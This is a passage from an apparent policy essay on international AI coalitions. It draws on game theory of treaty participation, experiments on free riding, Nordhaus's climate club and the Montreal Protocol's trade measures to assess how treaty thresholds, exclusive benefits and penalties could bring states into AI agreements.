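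Those 40 were less than a third of the WTO's membership. China and Mexico, the eighth- and ninth-largest exporters, were not among them and could not stop the agreement. Only a participant with more than about a tenth of the trade could have blocked it alone. The text also let participants proceed if they fell somewhat short of 90 per cent, which weakened that veto. The agreement later grew to 82 participants with about 97 per cent of the trade, according to the WTO's *Information Technology Agreement*.

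An AI treaty could require its participants to hold a combined 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power. They could not reach that threshold without the United States, however many other states ratified, because all other countries together have at most 28 per cent on any of the estimates above.

Whether China could veto a coalition with a 90 per cent threshold would depend on which figures were used. The other states could reach only 85 per cent by the UN panel's figures, so China would have a veto. It would lose that veto under Epoch AI's October figures, by which the others could just reach 90 per cent. The founders of the Information Technology Agreement avoided this kind of dispute by having the WTO's secretariat calculate the shares from the latest trade data. No body does this for computing power, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the available Chinese figures as lower bounds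 because so much is undisclosed.

A share threshold also suits some tasks better than others. Countries outside the Information Technology Agreement did not undo the tariff cuts made by its members. Incident reporting and common standards for a market can likewise work when some countries stay out. A ban on dangerous systems fits a share threshold less well, because someone could build such a system in one of the countries that make up the remaining 10 per cent.

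### When more states become capable

A coalition that includes every capable state today may not include them all in five years, because better algorithms and training data reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. Stanford HAI reports that a model nearly 90 times smaller than Grok 4, a large model from Elon Musk's company xAI, achieved comparable results on several benchmarks through more careful selection of its training data. Similar benchmark scores do not show equal ability, and the leading developers have since built better models. But a model that can help someone make a pandemic virus is still dangerous after better models exist.

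More states can become able to train a dangerous AI system even if national shares of computing power stay the same, because the world total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A state with one-hundredth of the computing power needed would have enough in just under four years if it kept pace with that growth. If better algorithms also halved the requirement every year, it would take about two and a half years.

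Advanced chips are spreading more slowly than this might suggest. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028. Export policy could change China's supply of computing power much faster. According to the Council on Foreign Relations report *China's AI Chip Deficit*, selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

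Open-weight models are harder to contain because their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download, including states and private groups that could not train one themselves. The United Nations panel judges that developers have almost no ability to prevent misuse after release, since others can retrain the model for malicious purposes. A coalition could not recall a published model that proved dangerous, so every state whose developers might publish one would need to join beforehand.

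Wider capability gives a coalition for testing or safety research more potential contributors, and it makes incident reporting more useful. It makes the objection serious for a coalition focused on prevention, but it is not a reason to wait. The MIRI team argues that each year of progress in algorithms and hardware will make dangerous projects harder to stop, so governments should start prevention while few states can run such projects.

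To allow for change, the founders could define critical participants by a measure that an agreed body recalculates every year, rather than by a fixed list. They would still have to persuade each newly capable state to join, and a state that has just caught up may be especially reluctant to stop.

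## Free riding and the size of coalition that holds together

Even a coalition with the right members can break up. A state that leaves stops contributing but still benefits from what the others do, which economists call free riding. Premise 3, that the group will hold together, is true only if each member would lose more than it would gain by leaving.

In the early 1990s, economists adapted a theory of price-fixing cartels to study how many countries would stay in an environmental agreement that nobody could force them to join. Scott Barrett published one of the standard versions in 1994. These models predicted small coalitions, often of no more than three countries.

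### The participation game

In the first stage of the game, each country decides whether to join the coalition. In the second, the members choose the effort that is best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) gives a version simple enough to solve by hand.

Suppose N identical countries can each make an effort x, such as cutting emissions or paying for safety research. Each unit of effort gives every country a benefit b. A country's effort costs it cx²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last.

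- A country acting alone counts only its own benefit. It maximizes bx − cx²/2 and chooses x = b/c.
- A coalition of m countries counts the benefit to all its members. For each of them it maximizes mbx − cx²/2 and chooses x = mb/c.

Now suppose one member leaves. Its own effort drops by (m − 1)b/c. The other m − 1 members have one beneficiary fewer to consider, so each cuts its effort by b/c, which removes another (m − 1)b/c. The country that left therefore loses benefits worth 2(m − 1)b²/c. In return it saves (m² − 1)b²/2c in costs. It will stay only if the loss is at least as large as the saving:

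2(m − 1) ≥ (m² − 1)/2, or m² − 4m + 3 ≤ 0, or (m − 1)(m − 3) ≤ 0.

The condition holds only when m is between 1 and 3. A stable coalition, one that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, can therefore have at most three members. In larger coalitions the saving from leaving grows with the square of m, while the loss grows only in proportion to m.

The table shows the results for ten countries, with effort in units of b/c and payoffs (benefits minus costs) in units of b²/c.

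| Members | Total effort | Payoff to each member | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9.5 (every country) | – |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 81.5 |

Total effort is 10 without a coalition, 16 with the stable coalition of three and 100 if all ten countries join. Every country would be about five times better off in the full coalition than with no coalition, but any one of them could do better still by leaving while the other nine stayed in.

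The condition for staying does not depend on b, c or N. Every country makes more effort when the problem is more serious or the remedy is cheaper, but the coalition does not grow.

Real agreements are much bigger than the game predicts. According to Harstad's lecture notes *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, the average environmental agreement has 25 countries, and more than three-quarters have over five. Large agreements may survive because they require little of their members, as Downs and his co-authors suspected was true of treaties with high compliance. The game may also leave out something that holds real coalitions together.

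### Making every member decisive

The model leaves out the minimum participation clause, which keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough states have joined. Suppose the treaty among the ten countries requires all ten. If one country stays out, the treaty never takes effect, and that country gets 9.5 instead of the 81.5 it would have gotten by free riding on the other nine. It therefore prefers to join and get 50.

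A lower threshold also works. If the treaty requires six members, each member gets 22, and any member that left would end the agreement and get only 9.5. A seventh country would not join, because it gets 39.5 outside and would get 27.5 inside. The clause therefore fixes the size of the coalition but does not determine which countries join, and each would rather be one of the four outside.

This may explain the finding in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003) that all the countries in a negotiation may agree on a minimum participation clause even when some do not intend to sign. In the ten-country game, a country that plans to stay out has good reason to want a high threshold for the others.

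The clause depends on a threat the members may not want to carry out. If nine countries have ratified and the tenth refuses, each of the nine would get 41.5 by going ahead without it but only 9.5 by letting the treaty fail. A country that expects them to waive the clause will stay out. By this logic, the leeway in the Information Technology Agreement's 90 per cent threshold weakened both each participant's veto and the pressure to join.

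If the members do hold to the clause, each required state has a veto. With a threshold of ten, every country stands to gain 40.5 from the treaty, so the last to ratify can demand a large concession from the other nine. That country may also fail to ratify for reasons unrelated to bargaining. The test-ban treaty, which requires ratification by 44 listed states, has still not entered into force.

Köke and Lange (2013), in *Negotiating Environmental Agreements under Ratification Uncertainty*, studied negotiators who do not know whether their own legislatures or voters will approve the text. A higher threshold makes each country more willing to ratify, because it will get more effort from others in return, but it also requires more countries to ratify. Suppose each of the ten countries has an independent 90 per cent chance of being willing. The chance that enough countries are willing is 35 per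 cent if the threshold is ten and 74 per cent if it is nine. Lowering the threshold from ten to nine raises expected total effort from about 41 to 63, even though one country will always stay out.

Köke and Lange found that requiring every country to ratify is best when uncertainty about ratification comes from events that move all countries in the same direction, and that a lower threshold can be better when each country has its own reasons to refuse. A serious AI accident might affect all countries this way. Ordinary changes of government affect countries individually, and drafters can expect several during any long ratification.

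### What else can enlarge a coalition

Harstad shows that more countries will stay if the agreement asks each to give less weight to the others' benefits than to its own. In the ten-country game, a weight of two-ninths is low enough to keep all ten. Each then makes 3 units of effort instead of 10, and the total of 30 is nearly twice what the stable coalition of three achieves, though less than a third of what is possible. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) likewise found that loose agreements with many members did more good than strict ones with few, although the loose ones ended sooner.

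The basic game assumes that when one member leaves, the others stay, but a government with foresight might expect further departures. If a country leaves a coalition of five, the remaining four are unstable, so another will leave and three will be left. The first country would then get 15.5, less than the 17.5 it had as one of five, so it stays. By this reasoning, coalitions of three, five and eight are stable, and the coalition of eight would supply 66 units of effort. The reasoning assumes that countries can leave but not return.

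States deal with each other for decades, so they can punish a member that breaks its promises. Suppose all ten countries have joined and one secretly does only what it would do alone. It gets 90.5 that year instead of 50, but if the others find out and stop cooperating for good, it gets 9.5 in every later year. It gains 40.5 once and loses 40.5 every year after that, so it will comply if it values next year at least half as much as this one. If the others have only a one-in-four chance of detecting the breach, it will comply only if it values next year at least 80 per cent as much as this one.

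In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett doubts that such punishments are credible. Countries can renegotiate, and after a breach they would usually do better to restore cooperation than to give it up forever. He argues that with three or more countries, the possibility of renegotiation may prevent any treaty from sustaining full cooperation. His "depressing" conclusion is that cooperation is often hardest when countries have the most to gain from it. In those cases, countries gain so much from free riding that only a severe punishment would deter it, and severe punishments also hurt the countries that impose them.

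Barrett and Harstad disagree about whether cheating or staying out is the bigger problem. Barrett reasons that a treaty strong enough to stop members from leaving can also stop smaller breaches without further measures. Harstad thinks compliance is arguably harder to secure, because the other countries adjust at once when a country stays out but keep contributing until they notice that a member is cheating. Harstad's point seems more relevant to AI, since a government could hide a training run more easily than a refusal to sign.

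**Longer commitments.** In another of Harstad's models, countries agree on emissions but decide for themselves how much to invest in green technology. They invest little when a new round of bargaining is near, because a country that already has the technology will be asked to cut more. If an expected member stays out, the rest may sign only a short agreement in the hope that it will soon return. They then invest little, which hurts the absent country too. This makes staying out less attractive, so the coalition can grow well beyond three members. The effect disappears if the agreement also covers investment. Harstad concludes in his lecture notes that members should choose the length of an agreement only after they know who has joined.

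When all countries are alike, payments among members cannot hold a coalition together. Four members have a total of 56, but it would take 62 to keep them all from leaving. The six outsiders could easily cover the shortfall of 6, since each would lose that much if the coalition shrank to three, but each would prefer another outsider to pay. Barrett concludes that compensating payments alone have virtually no effect on the cooperation countries can sustain.

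Payments become more useful when countries differ, because a country that gains a lot can pay one that gains little. Harstad reports that differences between countries often shrink coalitions, but that payments can make a large coalition possible when the differences are great. Countries differ very greatly in AI, and those with the most to offer are often the ones that others want to pay to show restraint.

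### How much depends on the shape of costs

The limit of three also depends on how the cost of effort rises. In the basic game, each unit of effort costs a fixed amount more than the one before. Karp and Simon (2012) prove in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* that no more than three countries will stay in a coalition if these increases are constant or growing and each unit of effort brings the same benefit. If the increases shrink over some range, a stable coalition can have any number of members.

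Smaller increases in cost are normal where countries can switch technologies. Costs climb as the cheap measures run out, and then a new technology supplies much more at roughly the same price. Over that range, members increase their effort a lot when a country joins and cut it a lot when one leaves, so a country has more to lose by leaving. Karp and Simon conclude that economists have been too quick to tell governments that an agreement cannot succeed without punishments. Their proof shows that large coalitions are possible, but not that the costs of any particular problem have the right shape.

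Karp and Simon also discuss an example from Barrett in which effort is a yes-or-no choice, as it would be if countries had to decide whether to ban a certain kind of AI training. Suppose there are ten countries, and each country's ban costs it 6.5 and gives every country a benefit of 1. A group of fewer than seven would lose by adopting the ban together, so seven is the smallest group that will act. If one of the seven left, the other six would give up the ban, so all seven stay even without a treaty clause that makes the ban depend on each of them.

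However, the coalition is large only when its members gain little. If the ban cost 2.5 instead of 6.5, it would be worthwhile for a coalition of just three countries, and a fourth would have no reason to join. The world's total gain would fall slightly, from 24.5 to 22.5, despite the lower cost.

### Experiments on founding an institution

All these results assume that countries care only about their own payoffs. Experiments can test whether people behave that way when they face the same incentives. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) put students in Amsterdam into groups of four for 20 rounds. Each student received 20 points a round and could keep them or contribute them to a common project. In one version, every point contributed gave 0.4 points to each of the four students, so contributing helped the group but left the contributor worse off.

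Before contributing, the students could found an institution. Each said whether they were willing to join, and those who were willing then voted. If all voted yes, they had to contribute everything they had, while anyone outside could still contribute nothing. The members split the institution's cost of 2 points.

With three members, each would get about 23 points, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. The student outside would get 44. Selfish players should accept this because 23 is more than 20, so the theory predicted institutions of three. But groups with three willing students founded the institution only 23 per cent of the time. When all four were willing, they founded it 69 per cent of the time, and 94 per cent in the last five rounds. Overall, the students founded an institution in 43 per cent of rounds, and 83 per cent of these institutions included everyone.

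In a second version, each point contributed gave every student 0.65 points, so two members were enough to make an institution profitable. Students founded an institution in 61 per cent of the rounds in which anybody was willing, and 68 per cent of these institutions included all four students. In the first version, being able to found an institution raised average contributions from 5.0 to 10.6 points. In the second, average contributions were 12.4 points without that option and 14.1 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

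Kosfeld and colleagues think the students refused out of a sense of fairness, and would rather forgo a gain than let someone else profit more from their effort. The refusals may also have been tactical, because the same four students played together for 20 rounds and could hope that the one outside would give in. Either way, the students turned down a profitable small coalition about three times in four because one person had stayed out, which is a discouraging result for coalitions of the willing.

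Larger groups formed institutions less often. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), in *The Detrimental Effect of Group Size on Institution Formation*, ran a similar experiment with 308 students in groups of four, eight and twelve. An institution that covered a given share of the group was equally profitable at every group size. The share of rounds with an institution fell from 41 per cent in groups of four to 15 per cent in groups of eight and 11 per cent in groups of twelve. When a vote failed because a few students had stayed out, those students changed their minds in the next round 45 per cent of the time in groups of four, but only 28 per cent in the larger groups.

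About a fifth of the students always voted against an institution that included most of the group but not everyone. This share did not depend on group size, but a larger group was more likely to contain at least one such student, who could block the institution under the unanimity rule. About 42 per cent of the groups of four had one, compared with 90 per cent of the groups of twelve. A coalition that needs the consent of all its founders can thus have the same veto problem it was meant to escape. Unlike the students, however, real founders can sign without the objector.

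### Experiments on what members must promise

Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested the participation game more directly. They divided 500 students in Magdeburg into groups of ten, with costs that rose as in Barrett's model. A selfish student acting alone would contribute 5, and the group would do best if everyone contributed 50. Each group played under one of five rules.

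| Rule | Members predicted | Average members | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coalition | – | – | 12.3 |
| Members contribute what is best for the coalition | 3 | 3.5 | 12.1 |
| Members contribute half of that | 6 | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| Each member proposes a minimum, and the lowest proposal binds all members | 3, though other sizes are possible | 5.1 | 14.8 |
| All ten must take part, and the lowest proposal binds everyone | – | 10 | 22.1 |

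The basic prediction of three members was largely accurate. Coalitions under the strict rule did no better on average than groups without a coalition, partly because students acting alone gave more than selfish players would. That generosity declined over time, and in the last five rounds the strict coalitions did better than the groups without one.

Halving the obligation did not attract more members. This contradicts the theory that modest terms increase participation, and it should worry diplomats who plan to weaken a text to bring in more members. More students joined when members could set the terms after seeing how many had joined. The published version, *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2014), reports the same effect, but also reports that larger coalitions chose terms further below what would have been best for them.

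The highest contributions came from groups in which all ten students had to take part and the lowest proposal bound everyone. This "lowest common denominator" rule, which critics of the UN complain about, worked fairly well in the experiment because a student could propose a high minimum without risking having to pay alone. Some groups raised their proposals over time and came close to the best possible result. This is evidence for universal negotiations, with the large qualification that the experimenters made everyone take part, which no one can make states do.

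### What students can show about states

The students in Amsterdam earned about €24 each and those in Magdeburg about €12. They were anonymous, had equal power and knew exactly what each choice would pay. In Amsterdam, the experimenters also enforced every promise automatically. Governments have none of these advantages, and they answer to voters, companies and armed forces.

The 43 per cent and 11 per cent figures are therefore poor forecasts of how often states will found institutions. The experiments are more useful as tests of the theory. If people refuse a profitable coalition in a setting this simple, material gains alone are not enough to predict who will join. The claim that halving the obligation will attract states also needs other evidence if doing so attracts nobody in the experiments.

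It is uncertain whether officials share the students' dislike of free riders. Harstad writes that motives such as altruism and reciprocity are often harder to observe in international policymaking. Kosfeld and colleagues point to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that the United States signed but did not ratify. A Dutch advisory council later told its government not to adhere too strictly to the treaty's targets, partly because large countries such as the United States had not ratified it. The council may have been objecting to unfairness, but it could equally have judged that the treaty would achieve little without those countries. The treaty still entered into force with 37 countries committed to cuts, so many governments were willing to go ahead while a very large free rider stayed out.

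### Where AI fits the game

Safety research fits the game fairly well, because its findings also help countries that did not fund them. The model would predict that at most three countries cooperate, each doing two or three times as much as it would alone, while the rest do no more than they would have anyway. That outcome would be tolerable, since a few good teams may be enough. Incident reporting creates the same incentives but needs many members, so free riding would do more damage there.

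For limits on frontier AI, it helps that few states are capable of building it. A stable coalition of at most three members leaves out most of the countries that matter when there are ten, but if only three matter, it includes all of them and achieves the best collective outcome possible in the game. If only the United States and China mattered, each would do strictly better by staying in a coalition of two than by leaving it.

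The game also assumes that a country stays out because it wants to benefit from other countries' restraint without restraining itself. A government that does not believe AI is dangerous sees no benefit in that restraint, so it is not free riding when it refuses to join. No participation clause will bring it in, because it does not mind if the treaty fails. It will join only if it changes its mind about the risk or the coalition offers it something else.

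Rivalry is the most serious difference. In the climate game, members bear the burden of their effort but do not mind if outsiders prosper. A safety rule that slows AI development may also make its members lose their lead over countries that have not accepted it. In the ten-country game, a coalition of two gives each member a gain of only 0.5. If a member lost just 0.07 from falling behind each of the eight outsiders, the total loss of 0.56 would outweigh that gain, and even this small coalition would break up. The coalition of three, whose members were already indifferent between staying and leaving, would break up after even the smallest such loss.

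An agreement that takes effect only when every rival has joined avoids this problem, because no rival is left outside to pull ahead. All ten members would still get 50, and a country that refused would still fall back to 9.5. Rivalry strengthens the case for a minimum participation clause in any treaty that limits frontier AI, provided the clause names the rivals and the other members do not waive it. By the same reasoning, a coalition without the United States or China is better suited to work that does not slow its members down, unless the coalition can penalise outsiders, as the economist William Nordhaus proposed for a "climate club".

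Even if all the rivals joined, a member could still cheat. Repeated play deters cheating only if the other members can punish it later, and a member that secretly trained a much more capable system might gain a lead large enough to make their punishment harmless.

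## Shutting non-members out of benefits, and penalising them

The first half of premise 4 is that a coalition can get outsiders to join. To overcome free riding, it can reserve a benefit for members or penalise non-members.

### Withholding a benefit and imposing a penalty

A club good is a benefit that members share and can deny to non-members. James Buchanan set out the theory in 1965. His best-known example is a swimming pool, where each new member lowers everyone's share of the cost but adds to the crowding. Suppose a pool costs 900 a year and each member adds crowding equivalent to a cost of 1 a year for every user. With n members, the total cost to each is 900/n + n, which is lowest at n = 30, so thirty members have no reason to admit another.

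A successful club may therefore stop growing before it includes everyone. Any number of states can use the same safety test, but if members share a fixed stock of AI chips, each newcomer leaves less for the rest.

A penalty takes away something the outsider already had. A state shut out of a new club good is no worse off than before the club existed, while a state that faces a new tariff is worse off and may want to retaliate. A coalition that stops selling outsiders a product they have been buying for years is therefore penalising them, even if it calls the product a privilege of membership.

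Exclusive benefits and penalties can each hold a coalition together. In the ten-country game, a member of the full coalition would gain 31.5 by leaving. An exclusive benefit worth that much to each member would keep all ten in, and so would an equal penalty on any country that left. The amount needed rises steeply with membership, from 1.5 for a coalition of four to 7.5 for six and 31.5 for ten. The total penalty can rise too, because a larger coalition has more members to impose it. If each member could lower an outsider's payoff by 3.5 without lowering its own, a country leaving the full coalition would face nine such penalties, totalling 31.5. If each could lower it by only 1, the largest coalition that would hold together would have five members.

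### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed the best-known design for a coalition that penalises outsiders. Each member would keep its domestic price on carbon dioxide at or above an agreed minimum, such as $25 a tonne, through a tax or tradable permits. Members would also charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The club relies on this penalty because outsiders benefit from a cooler climate whether they join or not.

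Other economists had proposed taxing imports according to the carbon emitted in making them. Nordhaus objects that such a tax would miss most emissions. Coal-fired power stations, for example, are a major source of American emissions, but the United States exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity. A tariff on all goods, by contrast, puts pressure on the whole country.

Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of 15 regions. Some are single countries, such as China and India, and others are groups of countries, such as tropical Africa. Each region joins if that leaves it better off after the costs of cutting emissions, climate damage and tariffs. A coalition counts as stable only if no group of regions could gain by joining or leaving together, a stricter test than the one in the participation game. He combined four carbon prices with eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10 per cent, to make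 44 versions of the club.

Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. The table shows what tariffs could achieve.

| Minimum carbon price per tonne | Cut in emissions if all regions join | Effect of the tariff |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All regions join at a rate of about 2% or more |
| $25 | 18% | All regions join at a rate of about 2% or more |
| $50 | 36% | A 5% rate achieves over 90% of the possible gains |
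| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even at 10% |

In one of his examples, all other rich countries have joined a club with a $25 carbon price. Without a tariff, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year worse off inside the club than outside. With a 4 per cent tariff, it would gain $35.5 billion a year by joining and lose $8.6 billion by staying out, so it would be $44.1 billion a year better off inside.

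The club fails at $100 because the cost of membership rises much faster than the carbon price. In the model, quadrupling the price quadruples the required emissions cuts and makes the net cost of joining about sixteen times as high, while a given tariff rate does no more harm than before. At medium tariff rates, the $100 target led to a lower average carbon price than the $50 target because most regions chose to pay the tariff. A coalition with demanding rules therefore needs a much heavier penalty than one with mild rules.

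The burden also falls unevenly. Across the 40 versions with a tariff, Canada joined in 88 per cent and South Africa in 45 per cent. South Africa's economy emits a lot of carbon for its size, so it has to choose between expensive cuts and expensive tariffs. It is one of only two regions that often end up worse off than they would be with no club.

### Retaliation and other objections

Most sanctions hurt the countries that impose them. Nordhaus thinks a small tariff is an exception, because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers and the importing country gains. Members would then be glad to carry out a threat to impose one on non-members. But the gain depends on non-members not retaliating with their own tariffs. His model assumes they don't, and critics of the proposal now commonly object to that assumption.

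In the American example, the United States gains $36.7 billion by joining, from its tariffs on the remaining outsiders, and avoids $15.6 billion in losses from tariffs on its own exports. Retaliation would have to wipe out 84 per cent of that $52.3 billion before staying out became the better choice. A full trade war could do that, because it would turn the members' gains into losses and let the outsiders recover some of what they had lost.

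Governments have retaliated against climate measures before. In 2012 the European Union began charging foreign airlines for the emissions of flights to and from Europe. China barred its airlines from taking part, and the US Congress worked on a law that would let the US government do the same. That November, the EU suspended the charge for intercontinental flights.

Nordhaus would amend trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation. But under the WTO's founding agreement, an amendment to the rule against discriminating between members takes effect only when every member has accepted it, so the club would need the consent of the countries it meant to penalise. Nordhaus presents the club as an illustration, not a draft treaty, and warns that governments should link climate policy to trade only if the benefits justify the danger to the trading system.

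Karp and Sakamoto (2018), in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, doubt that penalties are necessary. They point out that Nordhaus reasons from one of the simplest models of cooperation. In their own model, any member can end an agreement and reopen negotiations. Members of a small, weak agreement soon do so, because the next one may be better for them. Members of a large agreement keep it unless they expect another large one to form quickly and let them free ride. Patient countries can therefore reach a lasting agreement after several failures, if they believe success is possible but difficult.

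The history of the Kyoto Protocol partly supports their criticism. When Nordhaus simulated that treaty without penalties, it collapsed every time. The actual treaty lost the United States and later Canada, but most countries with targets stayed until the first round of commitments ended in 2012. His model seems to underestimate how willing countries are to stay without a penalty. It may still be right that they will do little, because many Kyoto targets required little.

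### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful treaty to penalise outsiders protects the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foams, might be destroying it. According to an OECD history, the United States banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols in 1978, and British scientists presented evidence of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985.

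On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol. They included the United States, Japan, the main producers in western Europe, and developing countries such as Mexico, Egypt and Kenya. China and India did not sign. The protocol was open to every state from the start, but its drafters did not wait for all of them to join.

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 16* required at least eleven ratifications, from parties that accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986, before the protocol could enter into force. Countries that together accounted for more than a third of consumption could therefore have blocked it. The parties met the condition in time for 1 January 1989, the earliest date allowed.

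The parties had to freeze their production and consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then halve both in stages by the end of the 1990s. The treaty also let producers exceed the final limit by up to 15 per cent of their 1986 output, partly to supply developing countries (FCDO, 1990). Developing countries with low consumption could delay their cuts by ten years.

The original trade clause, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, required each party to ban imports of the controlled substances from non-parties within a year of the protocol's entry into force. From 1993, developing countries in the protocol could no longer export these substances to non-parties. Rich members still could, but had to count these exports towards their own consumption limits. The parties also had to list products that contained the substances, such as refrigerators, and stop importing those from non-parties.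 A country that stayed out could thus lose its suppliers of CFCs, its foreign customers for them and some of the market for its appliances.

Duncan Brack, who has studied the protocol's trade measures, notes that they did not apply to a non-party that submitted data showing it met the limits. The measures penalised countries for using too many CFCs, so a country that objected to the treaty on principle could stay out and still avoid them. Brack adds that negotiators later disagreed about whether the measures were mainly meant to bring countries into the treaty or to stop the industry from moving to countries outside it.

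These threats did not persuade China or India in the first years. Both were expanding their use of refrigerators and objected to paying for a problem that rich countries had caused. In 1990 the parties agreed in London to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. They set aside $160 million for the first three years and promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

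By September 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol. Since 1987 the parties have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the substances it originally controlled and have added others to it. The updated text in the Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol* (2019) has separate articles for several later groups of chemicals, including the hydrofluorocarbons that replaced many CFCs. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's current version of the trade clause extends the import ban to some of these chemicals.

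### Why the protocol worked

The trade ban is only one possible reason for this success. The United States also had little temptation to free ride. Its government estimated at the time that the protocol's cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring long-run benefits of more than $3 trillion, mainly from fewer skin cancer deaths. The country would have gained more than $1 trillion even if it had acted alone. Few countries see the benefits of their own AI safety rules as so much larger than the costs.

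It also helped that a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, the American company DuPont, made about a quarter. Governments could control supply through their factories without policing millions of refrigerators, and the companies expected to sell the replacements too.

Cheap substitutes are not a fully convincing explanation for the Montreal Protocol's success, because they were partly a result of the treaty, which promised a market to anyone who developed one. Aerosol makers could switch easily, but in 1987 industry had no ready replacement for CFCs in many other uses. DuPont did not announce that it would stop making CFCs until March 1988, six months after the signing.

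The fund's effect is the hardest to separate from the trade ban's, because China and India joined soon after the parties agreed on the money and as the export ban and product restrictions approached. Each probably made the other more effective. Nordhaus leaves payments between members out of his model because he thinks they make coalitions unstable. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally, for instance, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The Montreal fund left less room for such deals because it covered only the extra costs of compliance.

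Taiwan offers the best evidence that the trade ban itself worked. It could not join the protocol, because most governments do not recognise it as a state, and it received nothing from the fund. It adopted the protocol's limits anyway, and its large export industries had good reason to fear the restrictions. This one case does not show how many other countries the ban persuaded, which is hard to establish because a threat that works does not have to be carried out.

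Luck may also have played a part. Karp and Sakamoto cite an account by Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, in which chance shaped some of the important agreements. The Montreal Protocol shows that a treaty with a trade ban can grow from 24 countries to all of them. It is much weaker evidence that the same ban would work for a problem that is expensive to solve or involves thousands of producers.

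### Enforcement across many treaties

Steven Hoffman and colleagues looked for broader evidence in a synthesis of research on treaties, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail for the team to combine their results statistically, as Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, explained in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*

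Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security. In those five fields, enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference, so AI agreements that rely on reporting alone may have little effect.

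The team also found that treaties tended to have less effect when more countries had negotiated them. Poirier and Hoffman call this pattern suggestive and think treaty texts may weaken as negotiators try to satisfy everyone. The finding supports premise 1 only tentatively.

The evidence for premise 4 is less direct than it looks. The team uses "enforcement" to mean measures such as fining a country or expelling it from a treaty body. These punish members that break the rules, whereas Nordhaus's tariffs punish countries that never accepted them. Expulsion does resemble withholding a club good, because it hurts only if membership brings something valuable. That may be why, according to Poirier, trade and finance treaties worked with or without formal enforcement. A country that breaks a trade agreement risks losing access to its partners' markets, whether or not the agreement provides for it.

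Statistical studies of treaties are also less reliable because countries choose which treaties to join. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, took 94 statistical tests from 16 published studies on subjects that trade rules should hardly affect, such as torture and literacy. When they added WTO membership to each test as a possible cause, it appeared to have a statistically significant effect in 34 per cent of them, compared with about 10 per cent expected by chance. Membership of a treaty on trade in endangered species gave similarly high rates. This is probably because countries that join treaties already differ from those that don't in ways that researchers fail to measure.

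Chaudoin and colleagues expect this problem to make treaties look more effective than they are. The finding that most treaties achieve little is therefore more secure than the finding that trade treaties succeed. One of the largest benefits in the synthesis was a fall in child labour associated with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, and Chaudoin and colleagues give reason to doubt this kind of result. The enforcement result could mislead in a similar way if governments accept strict enforcement mainly where they already intend to comply.

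The timing of treaties' effects also complicates the case for legal penalties. Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that studies of ratification found much smaller effects than studies of signature, and that studies of entry into force found none. He attributes this to the social pressure that builds up during negotiations. Governments may also change their policies early because they expect the treaty to bind them, in which case the expected penalty would affect their behaviour before it took legal effect.

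### When exclusion works

Outsiders will join only if they want the benefit, or fear the penalty, more than they dislike the rule. In Nordhaus's model of a climate club, this condition held at a carbon price of $25 a tonne but not at $100. A coalition can make joining more attractive by asking for less or by paying part of the cost, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did for developing countries.

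Exclusion also works only if outsiders can't get the same benefits elsewhere. Countries outside the Montreal Protocol could still trade CFCs with each other, but they had fewer partners each time another country joined, so the pressure to join was much greater on the last few countries than on the first. If a large supplier stays out, exclusion can instead weaken the pressure, because every country the coalition excludes becomes that supplier's customer.

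Finally, members must be willing to accept losses from excluding others. The Montreal parties gave up little when they stopped trading in chemicals they were already phasing out, and the import ban protected their own manufacturers from cheaper foreign competitors. A coalition that has to give up profitable exports, or expects retaliation, will find it harder to get its members to comply. Governments can sometimes leave much of the enforcement to private companies, as with the blacklist of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering.

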